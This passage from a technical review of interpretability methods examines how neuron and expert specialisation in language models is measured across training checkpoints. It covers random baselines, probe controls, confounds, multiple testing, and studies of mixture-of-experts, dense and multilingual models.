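Such effects are easy to get with languages. A neuron with random input weights may happen to respond to the token "the", and it will then separate English from French almost perfectly. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem with sparse autoencoders, which re-express a model's activations as a list of features with only a few active at a time. In many settings, the features' automated interpretability ratings were about the same for trained and randomised Pythia models. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) notes that features from randomised models tend to fire on particular tokens rather than general concepts.

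In a training study, the step-0 checkpoint can serve as the untrained control, but its random weights remove all of the model's learning at once. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also lists narrower nulls, such as re-randomising one block or rotating a layer's activations. A rotation preserves all the information in a layer but replaces each neuron with a mixture of many. If the mixtures are as selective as the neurons were, the layer distinguishes the categories, but its individual neurons are not special.

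Misaligning the inputs is a useful control for claims that two networks contain the same neuron. Dravid and colleagues matched neurons in separately trained models when each neuron was the other's most correlated partner on the same text. The most correlated pair always meets this condition, so the method finds at least one match even between unrelated networks. To test the matches, they shuffled the token positions for one model. Each neuron kept the same set of activations, but the correlations now compared different tokens, and only about 20 to 100 matches remained. The same control would work for two checkpoints of one run.

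### Probes that learn the task themselves

Probes, which are classifiers trained on a model's activations, can also produce false positives. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) gave every distinct word a random part-of-speech label and kept that label wherever the word occurred. The labels have no linguistic basis, so a probe can only memorise them. On activations from ELMo, a recurrent language model, a probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real labels and 92.8% on the random ones. A linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%. The difference between the two scores, which Hewitt and Liang call selectivity, is a property of the probe rather than of any neuron.

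The control also reversed the ranking of ELMo's first and second layers. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on the second layer (96.6%) than on the first, but its selectivity was higher, at 31.4 points compared with 26.0. The first layer may have had higher accuracy because word identity was easier to decode from it. Checkpoints can differ in the same way, so a rise in probe accuracy during training doesn't necessarily mean that the model has learned more grammar.

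Later work found flaws in these control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one label in the control, so the control rewards pure memorisation and is little like language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.48% on random labels. This made it look the least selective of the probes compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. A high control score counts against a probe only if the model's activations don't help with the control task, but activations that identify each word do help.

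Antverg and Belinkov found a related problem in rankings of individual hidden dimensions. Researchers would rank the dimensions with a probe, give the same probe only the top few, and take high accuracy as proof of a good ranking. But that accuracy depended largely on the probe. When Antverg and Belinkov paired each ranking with a different probe, a probe using a random or reversed ranking could beat another using the supposedly best one. This happened in about half of the 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer.

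They also tested whether the model used the dimensions. Shifting the top 50 for Spanish gender in layer 2 towards the values typical of the other gender made 49% of predictions wrong, and in 37% of all cases the model produced the right word in the wrong gender. Zeroing the same 50 changed only 1% of predictions, so that test alone would have suggested that the model hardly used them.

### Labels that stand for something else

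A neuron can pass a selectivity test on new text and still have the wrong label. If every French text in a dataset is a recipe and every English text is a news report, a neuron that responds to recipes in any language will appear to be strongly selective for French. Testing it on more French recipes will seem to confirm this. No statistical correction can separate two properties that always occur together, so the researcher needs to add French news or English recipes. In a study of training checkpoints, the apparent onset of French specialisation would actually be the point at which the neuron began responding to recipes.

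*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* acknowledges this limit in its own data, where the Chinese texts differ from the others in content and source as well as language. It also found that, within one subject or language, the neurons selected on multiple-choice questions overlapped by 35% with those selected on free-form text, compared with 61% to 67% for two samples in the same format. Some neurons labelled as mathematics neurons may therefore be responding to the exam-question format rather than to mathematics.

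Word frequency can mislead in the same way. If the chemistry texts contain more rare words than the news texts, a neuron that responds to any rare word will look like a chemistry neuron. Comparing words of similar frequency reduces this problem, and scoring neurons only on tokens that occur in every category is a stricter control. When *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* applied the stricter control, only 6 to 11 distinct tokens qualified, but the overlap gap was still 74% to 91% of its original size. Differences in vocabulary therefore explain only a small part of the gap, and the rest presumably comes from the context around the tokens.

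When a neuron's score for a text is its largest activation, as in the work of Zhang and colleagues, longer texts tend to score higher by chance. If the neuron's activations are pure noise, a 200-token text will outscore a 20-token text ten times out of eleven, because the highest of the 220 values is equally likely to fall on any token. If French texts are usually longer, almost every noisy neuron will seem to detect French, in new texts as well as the original ones. Cutting all texts to the same length removes the effect.

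In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues showed how much a label can depend on the dataset. They looked at the sentences that most strongly activated individual hidden dimensions in BERT's last layer. On questions from Quora, dimension 221 seemed to respond to questions about the meaning of songs. On Wikipedia passages, its top sentences described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

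Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how each set had been chosen. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets that ranked highest on a single hidden dimension, compared with 14% of sets drawn at random. But they also found one in 82% of the sets for random directions, which mix all the dimensions, so the patterns were real but not particular to single dimensions. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute them partly to BERT placing similar sentences close together, and partly to each dataset covering only a narrow region of the possible sentences. Unusual sentences were also overrepresented, with 1% of the Quora sentences filling 48% of the top places.

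Some meanings held across datasets. For each pair of a dimension and a token, Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether the token became steadily more or less common as activation rose. Within a single dataset, 23% to 30% of pairs showed such a trend, against 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% showed one in all four datasets, but that is about four times the share expected if the trends in the four datasets were independent.

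A common response has been to use more varied text. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) draws its examples for each neuron from at least two parts of the Pile, a large, mixed collection of text. The paper says the illusion could still recur if a neuron's strongest activations all come from one kind of text.

Another response is to use a control that preserves the confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will work when transplanted. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The paper therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position, and all 50 of its main probes still beat this control. A study of French neurons could likewise shuffle language labels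 only among texts of the same topic and similar length. Each group must contain both languages, so this method would not work for a dataset in which all the recipes are French.

### Many tests on checkpoints that resemble each other

Testing 10,000 neurons for ten categories at 50 checkpoints requires five million tests. If there were no specialisation, about 250,000 of them would fall below p = 0.05 by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.00000001. This makes even one false positive unlikely, but it misses many modest real effects.

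The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false positives among the results that pass. Sort the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, and find the largest $j$ for which

$$p_{(j)}\le \frac{j}{m}\,\alpha$$

The first $j$ results pass. With $m=10{,}000$ and $\alpha=0.05$, if 200 neurons pass, the cut-off is 0.001. At most about ten neurons, or 5% of the 200, would be expected to fall below it by chance. The correction has to cover every neuron, category and checkpoint the researcher examined, including those left out of the paper.

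Results from neighbouring checkpoints are correlated, because the checkpoints have nearly the same weights and researchers usually run them on the same text. If a few odd sentences make a neuron appear specialised for French at one checkpoint, they will probably do so at the next, so passing a test at 20 checkpoints in a row is weaker evidence than passing 20 independent tests. For example, if the chance error has a correlation of 0.94 between neighbouring checkpoints, and this correlation falls geometrically with distance, averaging over 34 checkpoints reduces the error only about as much as averaging over two independent ones.

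A shuffle test can account for this dependence. It shuffles the document labels, applies the same shuffled labels at every checkpoint, and records the highest score that any neuron reaches for any category at any checkpoint. After 1,000 shuffles, the 95th percentile of these maxima is a threshold that the highest chance score in the run would exceed only 5% of the time. If scores are naturally more variable at some checkpoints, standardising them first helps, because otherwise those checkpoints will set the threshold for all the others.

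Picking out the most striking change between checkpoints is also a form of selection, so the change needs to be checked on text that was not used to find it. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* used discovery text to find 240 cases in OLMoE where neuron rankings changed between neighbouring checkpoints but routing barely changed, and 209 of them met the same criteria on validation text. Such a test confirms that the change took place in this run, but repeat runs with other seeds are needed to show whether it would happen again.

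## Recording activations on labelled text, in dense and mixture-of-experts models

The most direct way to track specialisation is to run the same labelled text through every checkpoint and score each neuron on each label. Zhang and colleagues did this with two kinds of model from Google, T5 and Switch Transformer. T5 is dense, meaning that every neuron processes every token. Switch Transformer has nearly the same design, but every second feed-forward layer is a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to only one expert. Zhang and colleagues recorded neurons only in each model's encoder, which reads the text, and not in its decoder, which writes the output.

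Zhang and colleagues use 576 yes-or-no distinctions, which they call sub-functions, in three families. The 529 word-sense distinctions are each between sentences that use a word in one sense and sentences that use it in another, with 100 sentences for each sense. The 39 factual distinctions are each between true and false statements about one relation, such as the one between a country and its capital. The researchers made the false statements by swapping the wrong person, place or thing into true ones. The other eight distinctions come from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests, and include judging sentiment and spotting paraphrases.

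Each neuron's score was the higher of two average precisions, one computed from its activations and the other from its negated activations. A neuron whose activation drops whenever "bank" means a riverside can therefore score as high as one whose activation rises.

### Functional experts

Zhang and colleagues next tested whether the best neurons for one family gather in the same experts. For each sub-function, they took the top 1% of neurons in a layer and counted how many fell into each expert, then added up each expert's counts over all the sub-functions in the family. If the top neurons were scattered at random, the count for one sub-function would follow a hypergeometric distribution, which describes drawing without replacement. Zhang and colleagues call an expert functional if the probability of getting a total at least as high as its own by random scattering is below 0.001.

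In a hypothetical layer of 3,200 neurons split equally among 16 experts, each of the 39 factual sub-functions would have 32 top neurons. That makes 1,248 top-neuron places, or an average of 78 per expert. An expert would need a little over 100 places to count as functional. An expert with 156 would have a "modularisation degree" of 2, meaning twice the average.

T5 has no experts, so Zhang and colleagues divided its neurons into groups with a method called MoEfication, which relies on correlations among the neurons. The division is only a labelling, and the model computes exactly what it did before. They ran the same test on random groups of neurons and on untrained models. The share of experts or groups that passed was:

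| Model and grouping | Word senses | Facts | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch Transformer, untrained, random groups | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Switch Transformer, trained, random groups | 22.6% | 5.2% | 0.3% |
| Switch Transformer, trained, its own experts | 35.4% | 26.0% | 21.9% |
| T5, untrained, random groups | 1.6% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| T5, trained, random groups | 25.2% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| T5, trained, MoEfication groups | 33.8% | 21.4% | 12.0% |

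With a threshold of 0.001, about 0.1% of random groups should pass by chance, and the rate in untrained models is mostly close to that. In trained models, however, almost a quarter of random groups pass the test for word senses, even though a random group has no function. This happens because the test treats the sub-functions as independent, but in a trained model, a neuron that ranks high for one word-sense distinction often ranks high for many others. A random group that happens to contain a few such neurons gets a large total.

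The real experts should therefore be compared with random groups in the same trained model. In Switch Transformer, the difference is modest for word senses (35.4% for experts against 22.6% for random groups) and much larger for tasks (21.9% against 0.3%). The functional groups in T5 also contain more than their share of top neurons, with a modularisation degree of 2.0 for word senses and 3.3 for tasks.

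Some of this clustering results from how the neurons were grouped. MoEfication groups correlated neurons, which tend to rank high for the same functions. The result for T5 is still informative, because MoEfication doesn't guarantee that its groups will match functions that people recognise. In Switch Transformer, all the neurons in an expert receive the same tokens, which could make them look alike even before training. An untrained Switch Transformer divided into its own experts would show how much this matters, but the comparison includes untrained models only with random groups.

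The evidence that the models depend on these experts is also mixed. Disturbing the top experts in T5 reduced its performance to near chance. For Switch Transformer, Zhang and colleagues restricted the router in the last four layers to certain experts, then trained the model briefly on each of seven tasks. Average accuracy was 73.2% with all experts available, 74.5% with only the functional ones and 72.8% with an equal number of non-functional ones. Avoiding the functional experts lowered average accuracy by 0.4 points, while results on individual tasks varied by up to about four points between seeds. The brief training may have allowed the remaining experts to compensate.

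### Do experts settle before neurons?

To see when this structure appears, Zhang and colleagues trained their own T5 and Switch Transformer for 200,000 steps on 40 gigabytes of web text, saving a checkpoint every 5,000 steps. The share of functional experts rose quickly and then stayed roughly level. In Switch Transformer, it fluctuated widely around step 20,000 and took longer to settle than in T5. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Switch Transformer is harder to train because each expert learns only from the tokens that the router sends to it.

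Expert rankings settled after about 30,000 steps, and neuron rankings after about 150,000. Zhang and colleagues conclude that training is "coarse-to-fine", meaning that the model's modules form first and the neurons within them take on their specific functions later.

There is a less interesting explanation, which the comparison with random groups only partly excludes. Suppose that a tenth of the variation in neurons' scores is common to all neurons in the same expert and lasts from one checkpoint to the next. Another half belongs to the individual neuron and also lasts, and the remaining four tenths is individual and temporary. Neuron scores at two checkpoints then have a correlation of 0.6. In an expert of 200 neurons, averaging divides both individual parts by 200 but leaves the common part as it was, so the correlation between expert scores is

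$$\frac{0.1+0.5/200}{0.1+0.5/200+0.4/200}\approx 0.98$$

In a random group, the common part averages out along with everything else, and the correlation stays near 0.6. Real experts would therefore stabilise much sooner than either neurons or random groups, as Zhang and colleagues found. But in this example, nine tenths of the differences between neurons are unrelated to their experts. Early stability shows that the neurons in an expert share something lasting, though it could be quite small.

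The design also cannot detect changes in coarse structure that come from neurons moving between groups. Zhang and colleagues grouped T5's neurons at the last checkpoint and applied those groups to all the earlier ones. If two neurons worked together at step 20,000 but not later, the analysis would not have grouped them. Switch Transformer's architecture fixes its experts. In both models, the stabilisation score therefore describes the ranking of fixed groups and cannot show when the groups themselves formed. Repeating MoEfication at every checkpoint and comparing the results would test that directly.

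One of the paper's side experiments suggests that coarse structure can keep changing. It tested whether similar words share their best experts for word-sense distinctions in Switch Transformer, using the rank correlation between word similarity and the number of top experts in common. In the lowest mixture-of-experts layer, this correlation quickly reached 0.6 and stayed there. In three higher layers, it rose early and then fell steadily to about zero. The experts in those layers seem to have been organised by word similarity at first and then to have lost that arrangement, perhaps as they came to represent more abstract features.

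### Domains inside mixed experts

Researchers disagree about whether experts in current models specialise at all. The OLMoE paper reported that the model's router prefers certain experts for certain subject domains. The OpenMoE paper found that routing depends mostly on the token being processed, regardless of subject. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, argue that routing reflects the geometry of the model's internal vectors and does not necessarily indicate expertise in a domain. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* tries to settle the question by examining the neurons inside the experts.

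The paper uses nine groups of text. Chat, mathematics, medicine and Chinese each appear both as free-form text and as multiple-choice questions, and code appears only as free-form text. Each group has 128 documents, half for discovery and half for validation. For a text collection $D$, the score of neuron $i$ in expert $e$ is

$$I_{e,i}(D)=\lVert w_{e,i}^{\mathrm{out}}\rVert\sqrt{\sum_{t\in D}\left(p_e(t)\,a_{e,i}(t)\right)^2}$$

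where $a_{e,i}(t)$ is the neuron's activation on token $t$ and $p_e(t)$ is the router's weight for the expert, which is zero when the router passes it over. The product of activation, router weight and output-weight length is the length of the vector that the neuron adds to the layer's output, and the score combines these lengths over all tokens. Squaring removes the sign, so a strongly negative gated activation counts in full. A neuron with tiny output weights scores low however selective it is.

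Unlike average precision, this score does not compare one category with another, so a neuron that contributes heavily to every kind of text will rank near the top for all nine groups. This helps explain why the sets of top 6.25% neurons that the paper selects in OLMoE for two different domains share 24% of their members.

A neuron also scores higher if its expert receives more tokens. If two experts' neurons respond equally strongly, but one expert receives four times as many medical tokens, its neurons score twice as high for medicine. The overlap gap could therefore come entirely from the router, even if the neurons within an expert do not differ. The paper tests this in three ways.

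The first is the chance baseline described earlier, which preserves how many neurons each expert contributes. If expert $e$ has $N$ neurons and contributes $c_e$ to one set and $c_e'$ to the other, the expected overlap is

$$O_{\text{count}}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_e\frac{c_e\,c_e'}{N}$$

If two experts have 100 neurons each, and each sample's set of 20 has 18 neurons from the first expert and two from the second, the baseline is $(18^2+2^2)/(20\times100)$, or 16%. It would be 10% if it ignored which expert each neuron belongs to. In the paper's six finished models, the average overlap between two samples of one domain was 22 to 40 percentage points above the baseline that accounts for experts.

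In OLMoE, two domains that use the same expert tend to rely on different neurons in it. If domains differed only in routing, the neurons inside an expert would rank in the same order for every domain, and only the number selected from that expert would vary. The predicted overlap between domains would then be 40%, but the measured overlap is 24%.

The paper also divides each neuron's score by the square root of the number of tokens its expert received, to get the neuron's typical contribution per token. This reduces OLMoE's gap from 51 points to 38, so about a quarter of the original gap comes from how many tokens the router sends to each expert, and the rest from how strongly neurons respond to the tokens they get.

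In OLMoE, domain-related neurons are concentrated in a few experts. The seven experts with the most top neurons for a domain hold 64% of them, while an even spread over all 64 experts would put only 11% in any seven. Those could be the same seven heavily used experts for every domain. The paper therefore looks at exclusive neurons, which belong to only one domain's set. It calls an expert enriched for a domain if that domain has a significantly larger share of the exclusive neurons in the expert than in the layer as a whole. On average, 17% of OLMoE's experts are enriched for a given domain, and they hold 72% of that domain's exclusive neurons.

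The router also selects these experts more often for their own domain on validation text. In OLMoE, the experts enriched for a domain receive 30% of that domain's routing choices and 17% of the other domains' choices, so an expert enriched for code still processes plenty of other text. The difference between the two shares is 26 points in Qwen3 and under four in Qwen1.5, an older mixture-of-experts model from Alibaba. A study of routing alone could therefore easily find specialisation in one model and miss it in the other.

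In the control that used only tokens common to every group of text, the overlap in neurons between OLMoE's domains doubled from 24% to 48%. Many of the shared neurons thus seem to respond to the token itself, which is consistent with OpenMoE's findings. But the overlap within a domain also rose, to 86%, so the same token still activates partly different neurons in a medical text than in a chat. On this evidence both sides are partly right, and they disagreed largely because they treated an expert as the smallest unit that could specialise.

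### Does the model need its domain neurons?

A neuron can score high without the model depending on it, because later layers might not use what the neuron adds or other neurons might cancel it. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* therefore also removed the top 10% of neurons for one domain at a time from the six finished models. Without the code neurons, every model scored at most 0.4% on the programming tests HumanEval and MBPP, on which Qwen3 had scored 87% and 88% with them. Without the mathematics neurons, every model scored about 1% or less on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

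Removing a random 10% of neurons lowered scores by at most 16 points, so the damage depended on which neurons were removed. Removing the 10% of neurons that scored lowest across all domains did less harm in almost every case.

The experiments show that the removed neurons are important, but not that they matter more for one domain than for others, because the paper tested each damaged model only on tasks from the matching domain. The top 10% for code includes many neurons that also rank high for other domains, and removing them may leave the model unable to do anything. Testing the model on medical or Chinese questions after removing the code neurons would show whether the damage is specific to code.

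Such scores can be misleading. Qwen1.5's accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions, rose from 15% to 46% after it lost one of its two sets of medical neurons. The intact model had answered "maybe" to 472 of the 500 questions. Removing the neurons changed which answer it tended to give but did not make it better at medicine.

### A steady gap, with different neurons

The same paper reports the same measurements during the pre-training of OLMoE and OpenMoE. At OLMoE's first checkpoint, after 20 billion tokens, two samples from the same domain already shared 70.5% of their top neurons, while two different domains shared 20.8%. The gap hardly changed over the next 5 trillion tokens.

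| | OLMoE | OpenMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training checkpoints | 34, from 20B to 5,033B tokens | 7, from 200B to 1,100B tokens |
| Experts per layer, neurons per expert | 64, 1,024 | 32, 8,192 |
| Overlap gap, in points | 48.1 to 49.7 | 29.9 to 35.2 |
| Neuron ranks, neighbouring checkpoints (median correlation) | 0.939 | 0.842 |
| Expert ranks, neighbouring checkpoints (median correlation) | 0.990 | 0.916 |
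| Neuron ranks, first to last (mean correlation) | 0.337 | 0.450 |
| Expert ranks, first to last (mean correlation) | 0.433 | 0.526 |

OpenMoE's gap is smaller but also fairly steady. Its neurons seem to have kept their ranks better from first checkpoint to last, though its checkpoints cover only a 5.5-fold increase in training tokens, compared with 250-fold for OLMoE. The share of exclusive neurons in enriched experts rose from 49% to 63%, a change that the gap does not reflect. Domains therefore became more concentrated in particular experts even as the overlaps within and between domains declined.

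Sampling noise alone does not explain the neurons' changes of rank. In the OLMoE cases that the paper checked, neuron scores from two different samples of text had a correlation of about 0.85 at a single checkpoint, compared with 0.337 between the first checkpoint and the last. Of the 1% of neurons that changed most on discovery text, 89% changed in the same direction on validation text. In the OLMoE cases where routing had barely changed between neighbouring checkpoints, shifts between neurons in the same expert typically accounted for 78% of the total change, and shifts between experts accounted for the rest.

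Between neighbouring checkpoints, expert rankings were more stable than neuron rankings in 99% of comparisons for OLMoE and 76% for OpenMoE, which fits the coarse-to-fine pattern that Zhang and colleagues saw. Over all of pre-training, though, expert rankings were only slightly more stable than neuron rankings.

The mean correlation of OLMoE's expert rankings between neighbouring checkpoints is 0.985. If the changes at each of the 33 steps were independent, the correlation between the first and last checkpoints would be about 0.60. It is 0.433, which suggests that many small changes went in the same direction and added up. The experts kept drifting, even though their rankings changed little from one checkpoint to the next. Experts change more slowly than neurons, which is consistent with the coarse-to-fine account, but the idea that a model fixes its modules early and then fills in the details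 does not fit OLMoE.

The correlation of 0.337 covers all 65,536 neurons in a layer, which leaves unclear how far the top neurons themselves were replaced. A small top set could have stayed largely intact while the rest reshuffled. *Deconstructing Pre-training* (2026) traces how OLMoE's neurons contribute to factual knowledge during pre-training and reports something similar. About 1% of the neurons receive more than 45% of the positive updates, and this set persists throughout training and grows stronger. Removing the top 1% of neurons from OLMoE reduced by about 35% how often it ranked the right answer to a factual question among its ten best guesses. In OLMo-7B, a dense model, the same removal caused a drop of about 96%.

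The two papers use different scores and categories, so their findings of a lasting core for facts and a changing ranking for domains could both be correct. Counting how many of each domain's top neurons at 20 billion tokens are still among its top neurons at 5 trillion would help to reconcile them.

The recordings also do not show when the gap opened. Neurons in an untrained network can already separate Chinese or program code from English prose by the tokens alone, so some of the 50 points may have been there at step 0 rather than developing over the first 20 billion tokens of training. Running the same text through an OLMoE with random weights would measure this initial gap without any training. Finding out how the rest developed would require new checkpoints from the first 5,000 steps.

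### After pre-training

Post-training turns a model that continues text into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and later stages train the model towards preferred answers. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* compared the released stages of two open mixture-of-experts models, Instella and a later version of OLMoE.

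Supervised fine-tuning changed neuron rankings the most. The median correlation between rankings before and after fine-tuning was 0.972 in OLMoE and 0.853 in Instella, compared with above 0.997 for every later stage. In Instella, fine-tuning also raised the overlap between two samples of one domain from 64% to 68%, while later stages changed each overlap by at most 0.25 percentage points. The few changes in neurons during Instella's last two stages had little consistent direction across text samples, so they were probably mostly noise.

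In OLMoE, the correlation between neuron rankings before and after fine-tuning is higher than the typical correlation between two neighbouring pre-training checkpoints, which are about 150 billion tokens apart. Fine-tuning therefore does not necessarily reorganise a model more than pre-training does. Preference training noticeably changes a model's behaviour but seems to leave the ranking of neurons almost unchanged. A small adjustment to many neurons, or a change in the attention layers, could alter behaviour without affecting these rankings.

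### No experts for moral content

Reblitz-Richardson studied OLMoE over almost the same stretch of training and concluded that its experts never specialise. The study used 240 pairs of sentences, each with one sentence that had moral content and one that didn't. In one pair, a woman reports her company's illegal dumping in the first sentence and its quarterly earnings in the second. To get one input per sentence for the classifiers described earlier, Reblitz-Richardson averaged each sentence's token vectors and passed the average through every expert. Nearly every classifier did well at all 11 checkpoints.

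This sounds like a contradiction of the domain results, but the two studies measured very different things:

| | *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* | Reblitz-Richardson |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | One neuron, weighted by the router | The whole output of one expert, ignoring the router |
| Category | Subject, language and question format | Moral or neutral, in sentences matched for topic and structure |
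| Measure | Which neurons add most to the output | How well a classifier can read the category |
| Sign of specialisation | Different neurons for different categories | A few accurate experts among many poor ones |

A classifier can detect moral content in an expert's output if the input contained it and the expert preserved it. Each expert received the same averaged vector and turned it into 2,048 numbers, which gives a linear classifier many features to use. Even an expert with random weights might pass the test, but Reblitz-Richardson did not try one. The averaged vector is also unlike an expert's normal inputs, which are single tokens that the router has chosen for it.

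As explained earlier, the Gini coefficient is poorly suited to accuracies. If they all lie between 84% and 100%, as they did in the best layer of the finished model, the highest value it can take is

$$\frac{\sqrt{1}-\sqrt{0.84}}{\sqrt{1}+\sqrt{0.84}}\approx 0.044$$

Reblitz-Richardson suggests that 0.05 to 0.15 would indicate mild specialisation, which no set of experts with accuracies in this range could reach.

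The small differences in accuracy between experts may not have been real. In the best layer, the experts' accuracies had a standard deviation of 2.8 points, and with so few test texts, sampling error alone could produce a standard deviation of up to 2.6 points.

The router's probabilities are better evidence for Reblitz-Richardson's view. The average probability of choosing any expert never differed by more than 1.8 percentage points between moral and neutral sentences. This is a direct sign that OLMoE does not reserve experts for moral content, although averaging over the tokens in a sentence could hide preferences for particular words. If routing depends heavily on the token, a small difference is also expected because the sentences differ in only a few words. The finding does not extend to code or Chinese, which differ from other text in almost every token.

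The classifiers' success also doesn't tell us much about individual neurons. All 64 classifiers could succeed even if each expert contained a handful of neurons that respond strongly to moral content and a thousand that do not. Scoring the neurons inside each expert on the same pairs of sentences would make the two studies easier to compare.

### Neurons that predict the right answer

Dense models have no experts, so researchers study individual neurons directly. In *Triple Phase Transitions*, Nakagi, Tada and colleagues (2025) gave multiple-choice questions to the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 at three checkpoints, after 302 billion, 1.26 trillion and 3.9 trillion tokens. They recorded feed-forward activations at the last token of each prompt, just before the model answers. For each neuron, they fitted a linear regression that predicts its activation from which option is correct. The neuron's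 score is the correlation between its predicted and actual activations on held-out questions.

In the later layers, scores rose from each checkpoint to the next. Nakagi and colleagues also compared neurons' scores on three sets of questions, MMLU (57 academic and professional subjects), ARC (school science) and CommonsenseQA. In layer 25 of 32, neurons that scored high on MMLU also tended to score high on ARC, with a correlation of 0.864. Scores on CommonsenseQA were almost unrelated to either, with correlations of about 0.03. They conclude that some neurons come to specialise in all three tasks and others in only one or two.

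The labels in this experiment say only which option is correct. They carry no information about the subject of the question, so a neuron can score high without responding to science or to common sense at all. Suppose that a neuron fires whenever the model is about to answer "B", and that it has done so since early in training. While the model is guessing among four options, it answers "B" no more often when "B" is right, and the neuron's score is zero. If the model's accuracy later rises to 60%, with its answers spread evenly over the four letters, the score rises to

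$$\frac{4\times0.60-1}{3}\approx 0.47$$

although the neuron does exactly what it did before. The model as a whole has learned something, and this neuron now reports the result.

Answer format may also partly explain the pattern of sharing. MMLU and most ARC questions offer four options, while CommonsenseQA offers five. Neurons that help to produce a particular option label would work the same way for MMLU and ARC but might work differently for CommonsenseQA. Nakagi and colleagues list answer format among the possible reasons for the differences.

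The scores did not rise in the same way when the questions were in Japanese, which made up little of OLMo 2's training data. So the increase depended on the model being able to work out the answers, and was not a general effect of longer training. That fits a neuron specialising in a task, but it fits the unchanging "B" neuron equally well. Adding the model's own answer to the regression would help to distinguish the two explanations, because the activation of a neuron that merely promotes "B" should follow the model's choice even when it is wrong.

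## Languages as categories: neurons that become shared

The sets of neurons that OLMoE uses most for code and for medicine were already largely separate at its first checkpoint and stayed separate. Languages, by contrast, can come to share neurons during training. A multilingual model may start with some neurons that respond to "house" in English and others that respond to "casa" in Spanish, and end with neurons that respond to both. Riemenschneider and Frank looked for this merging in two BLOOM models, with 560 million and 7.1 billion parameters, and in the small 16-language model they trained themselves.

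### One word sense in many languages

They chose 200 noun senses, such as "earthquake" and "joy", from WordNet, a database that lists each meaning of a word separately. They used only 100 of these for the larger BLOOM and for their own model. For each sense, they collected English Wikipedia sentences that used it and translated them into the other languages with NLLB, a translation model. They then calculated every feed-forward neuron's average precision for each sense in each language. This gave them one list of neuron scores for "earthquake" in Spanish, another for the same sense in Hindi, and so on.

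If the same neurons detect earthquakes in both languages, the two lists should agree. Riemenschneider and Frank measured agreement in three ways. The first was the ordinary correlation $r$ between the lists, averaged over all $n$ combinations of sense and language pair with Fisher's transformation:

$$\bar r=\tanh\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\operatorname{artanh} r_j\right)$$

This average gives high correlations extra weight, so a few closely related languages can raise it. For correlations of 0.2 and 0.9, it is 0.68, while the plain mean is 0.55.

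The second measure was mutual information, which is how much knowing a neuron's score in one language reduces the uncertainty about its score in the other. It can detect relationships that a correlation misses. But if the scores were normally distributed, it would depend only on the correlation $r$, as $-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1-r^2)$, so the two measures are not independent evidence. The third measure was the overlap between the 500 highest-scoring neurons in each language.

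All three rose together. In the 560-million-parameter BLOOM, agreement was weak at step 1,000, much stronger at step 100,000, and hardly changed by step 400,000. By then, two languages shared about 83 of their top 500 neurons for the same sense. The model has roughly 100,000 feed-forward neurons, so two random sets of 500 would share two or three. Most of the sharing was in layers 10 to 17 of 24. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), which tracks learned features instead of neurons, also reports that multilingual models consolidate these features across languages during pre-training.

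These comparisons do not show what happened to any particular neuron. A Spanish earthquake neuron may have started responding to French as well, or other neurons that respond to both languages may have replaced it in the top 500. Following the neurons in the Spanish set from step 10,000 onwards would show which happened, and Riemenschneider and Frank's scores already contain the data needed to do this.

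### Spanish neurons, English text

Riemenschneider and Frank also tested whether these neurons affect the model's output. For each of the 200 senses, they took the top 500 neurons in Spanish and fixed each one at its median activation on Spanish sentences with that sense. They then had the 560-million-parameter BLOOM generate 100 texts per sense from only a start marker, and identified the language of each text automatically.

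| Training step | Language of the generated text |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | Mostly punctuation, in no identifiable language |
| 10,000 | Mainly Spanish, with some English, Portuguese and Chinese |
| 100,000 | Mainly English, followed by Chinese and Spanish |
| 300,000 | Mainly Chinese, English and French |
| 400,000 | Largely English, with much less Spanish |

At step 400,000, the Spanish earthquake neurons produced an English text about strong earthquakes in Japan, so they were apparently still specific to the topic but no longer to Spanish.

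The evidence for losing the language is stronger. A start marker does not indicate a language, so the model presumably defaults to the most common languages in its training data, English and Chinese. The Spanish neurons overrode that default at step 10,000 but not later. Text generated without any intervention at each checkpoint would show what the default was. Riemenschneider and Frank give examples for the topic but no count. In one example, earthquake neurons found on Chinese text led to an English passage about risks to a city and its infrastructure that never mentions an earthquake. Neurons found on Swahili text did not produce a notable amount of Swahili at any checkpoint, so the early language-specific stage may exist only for languages with enough training data.

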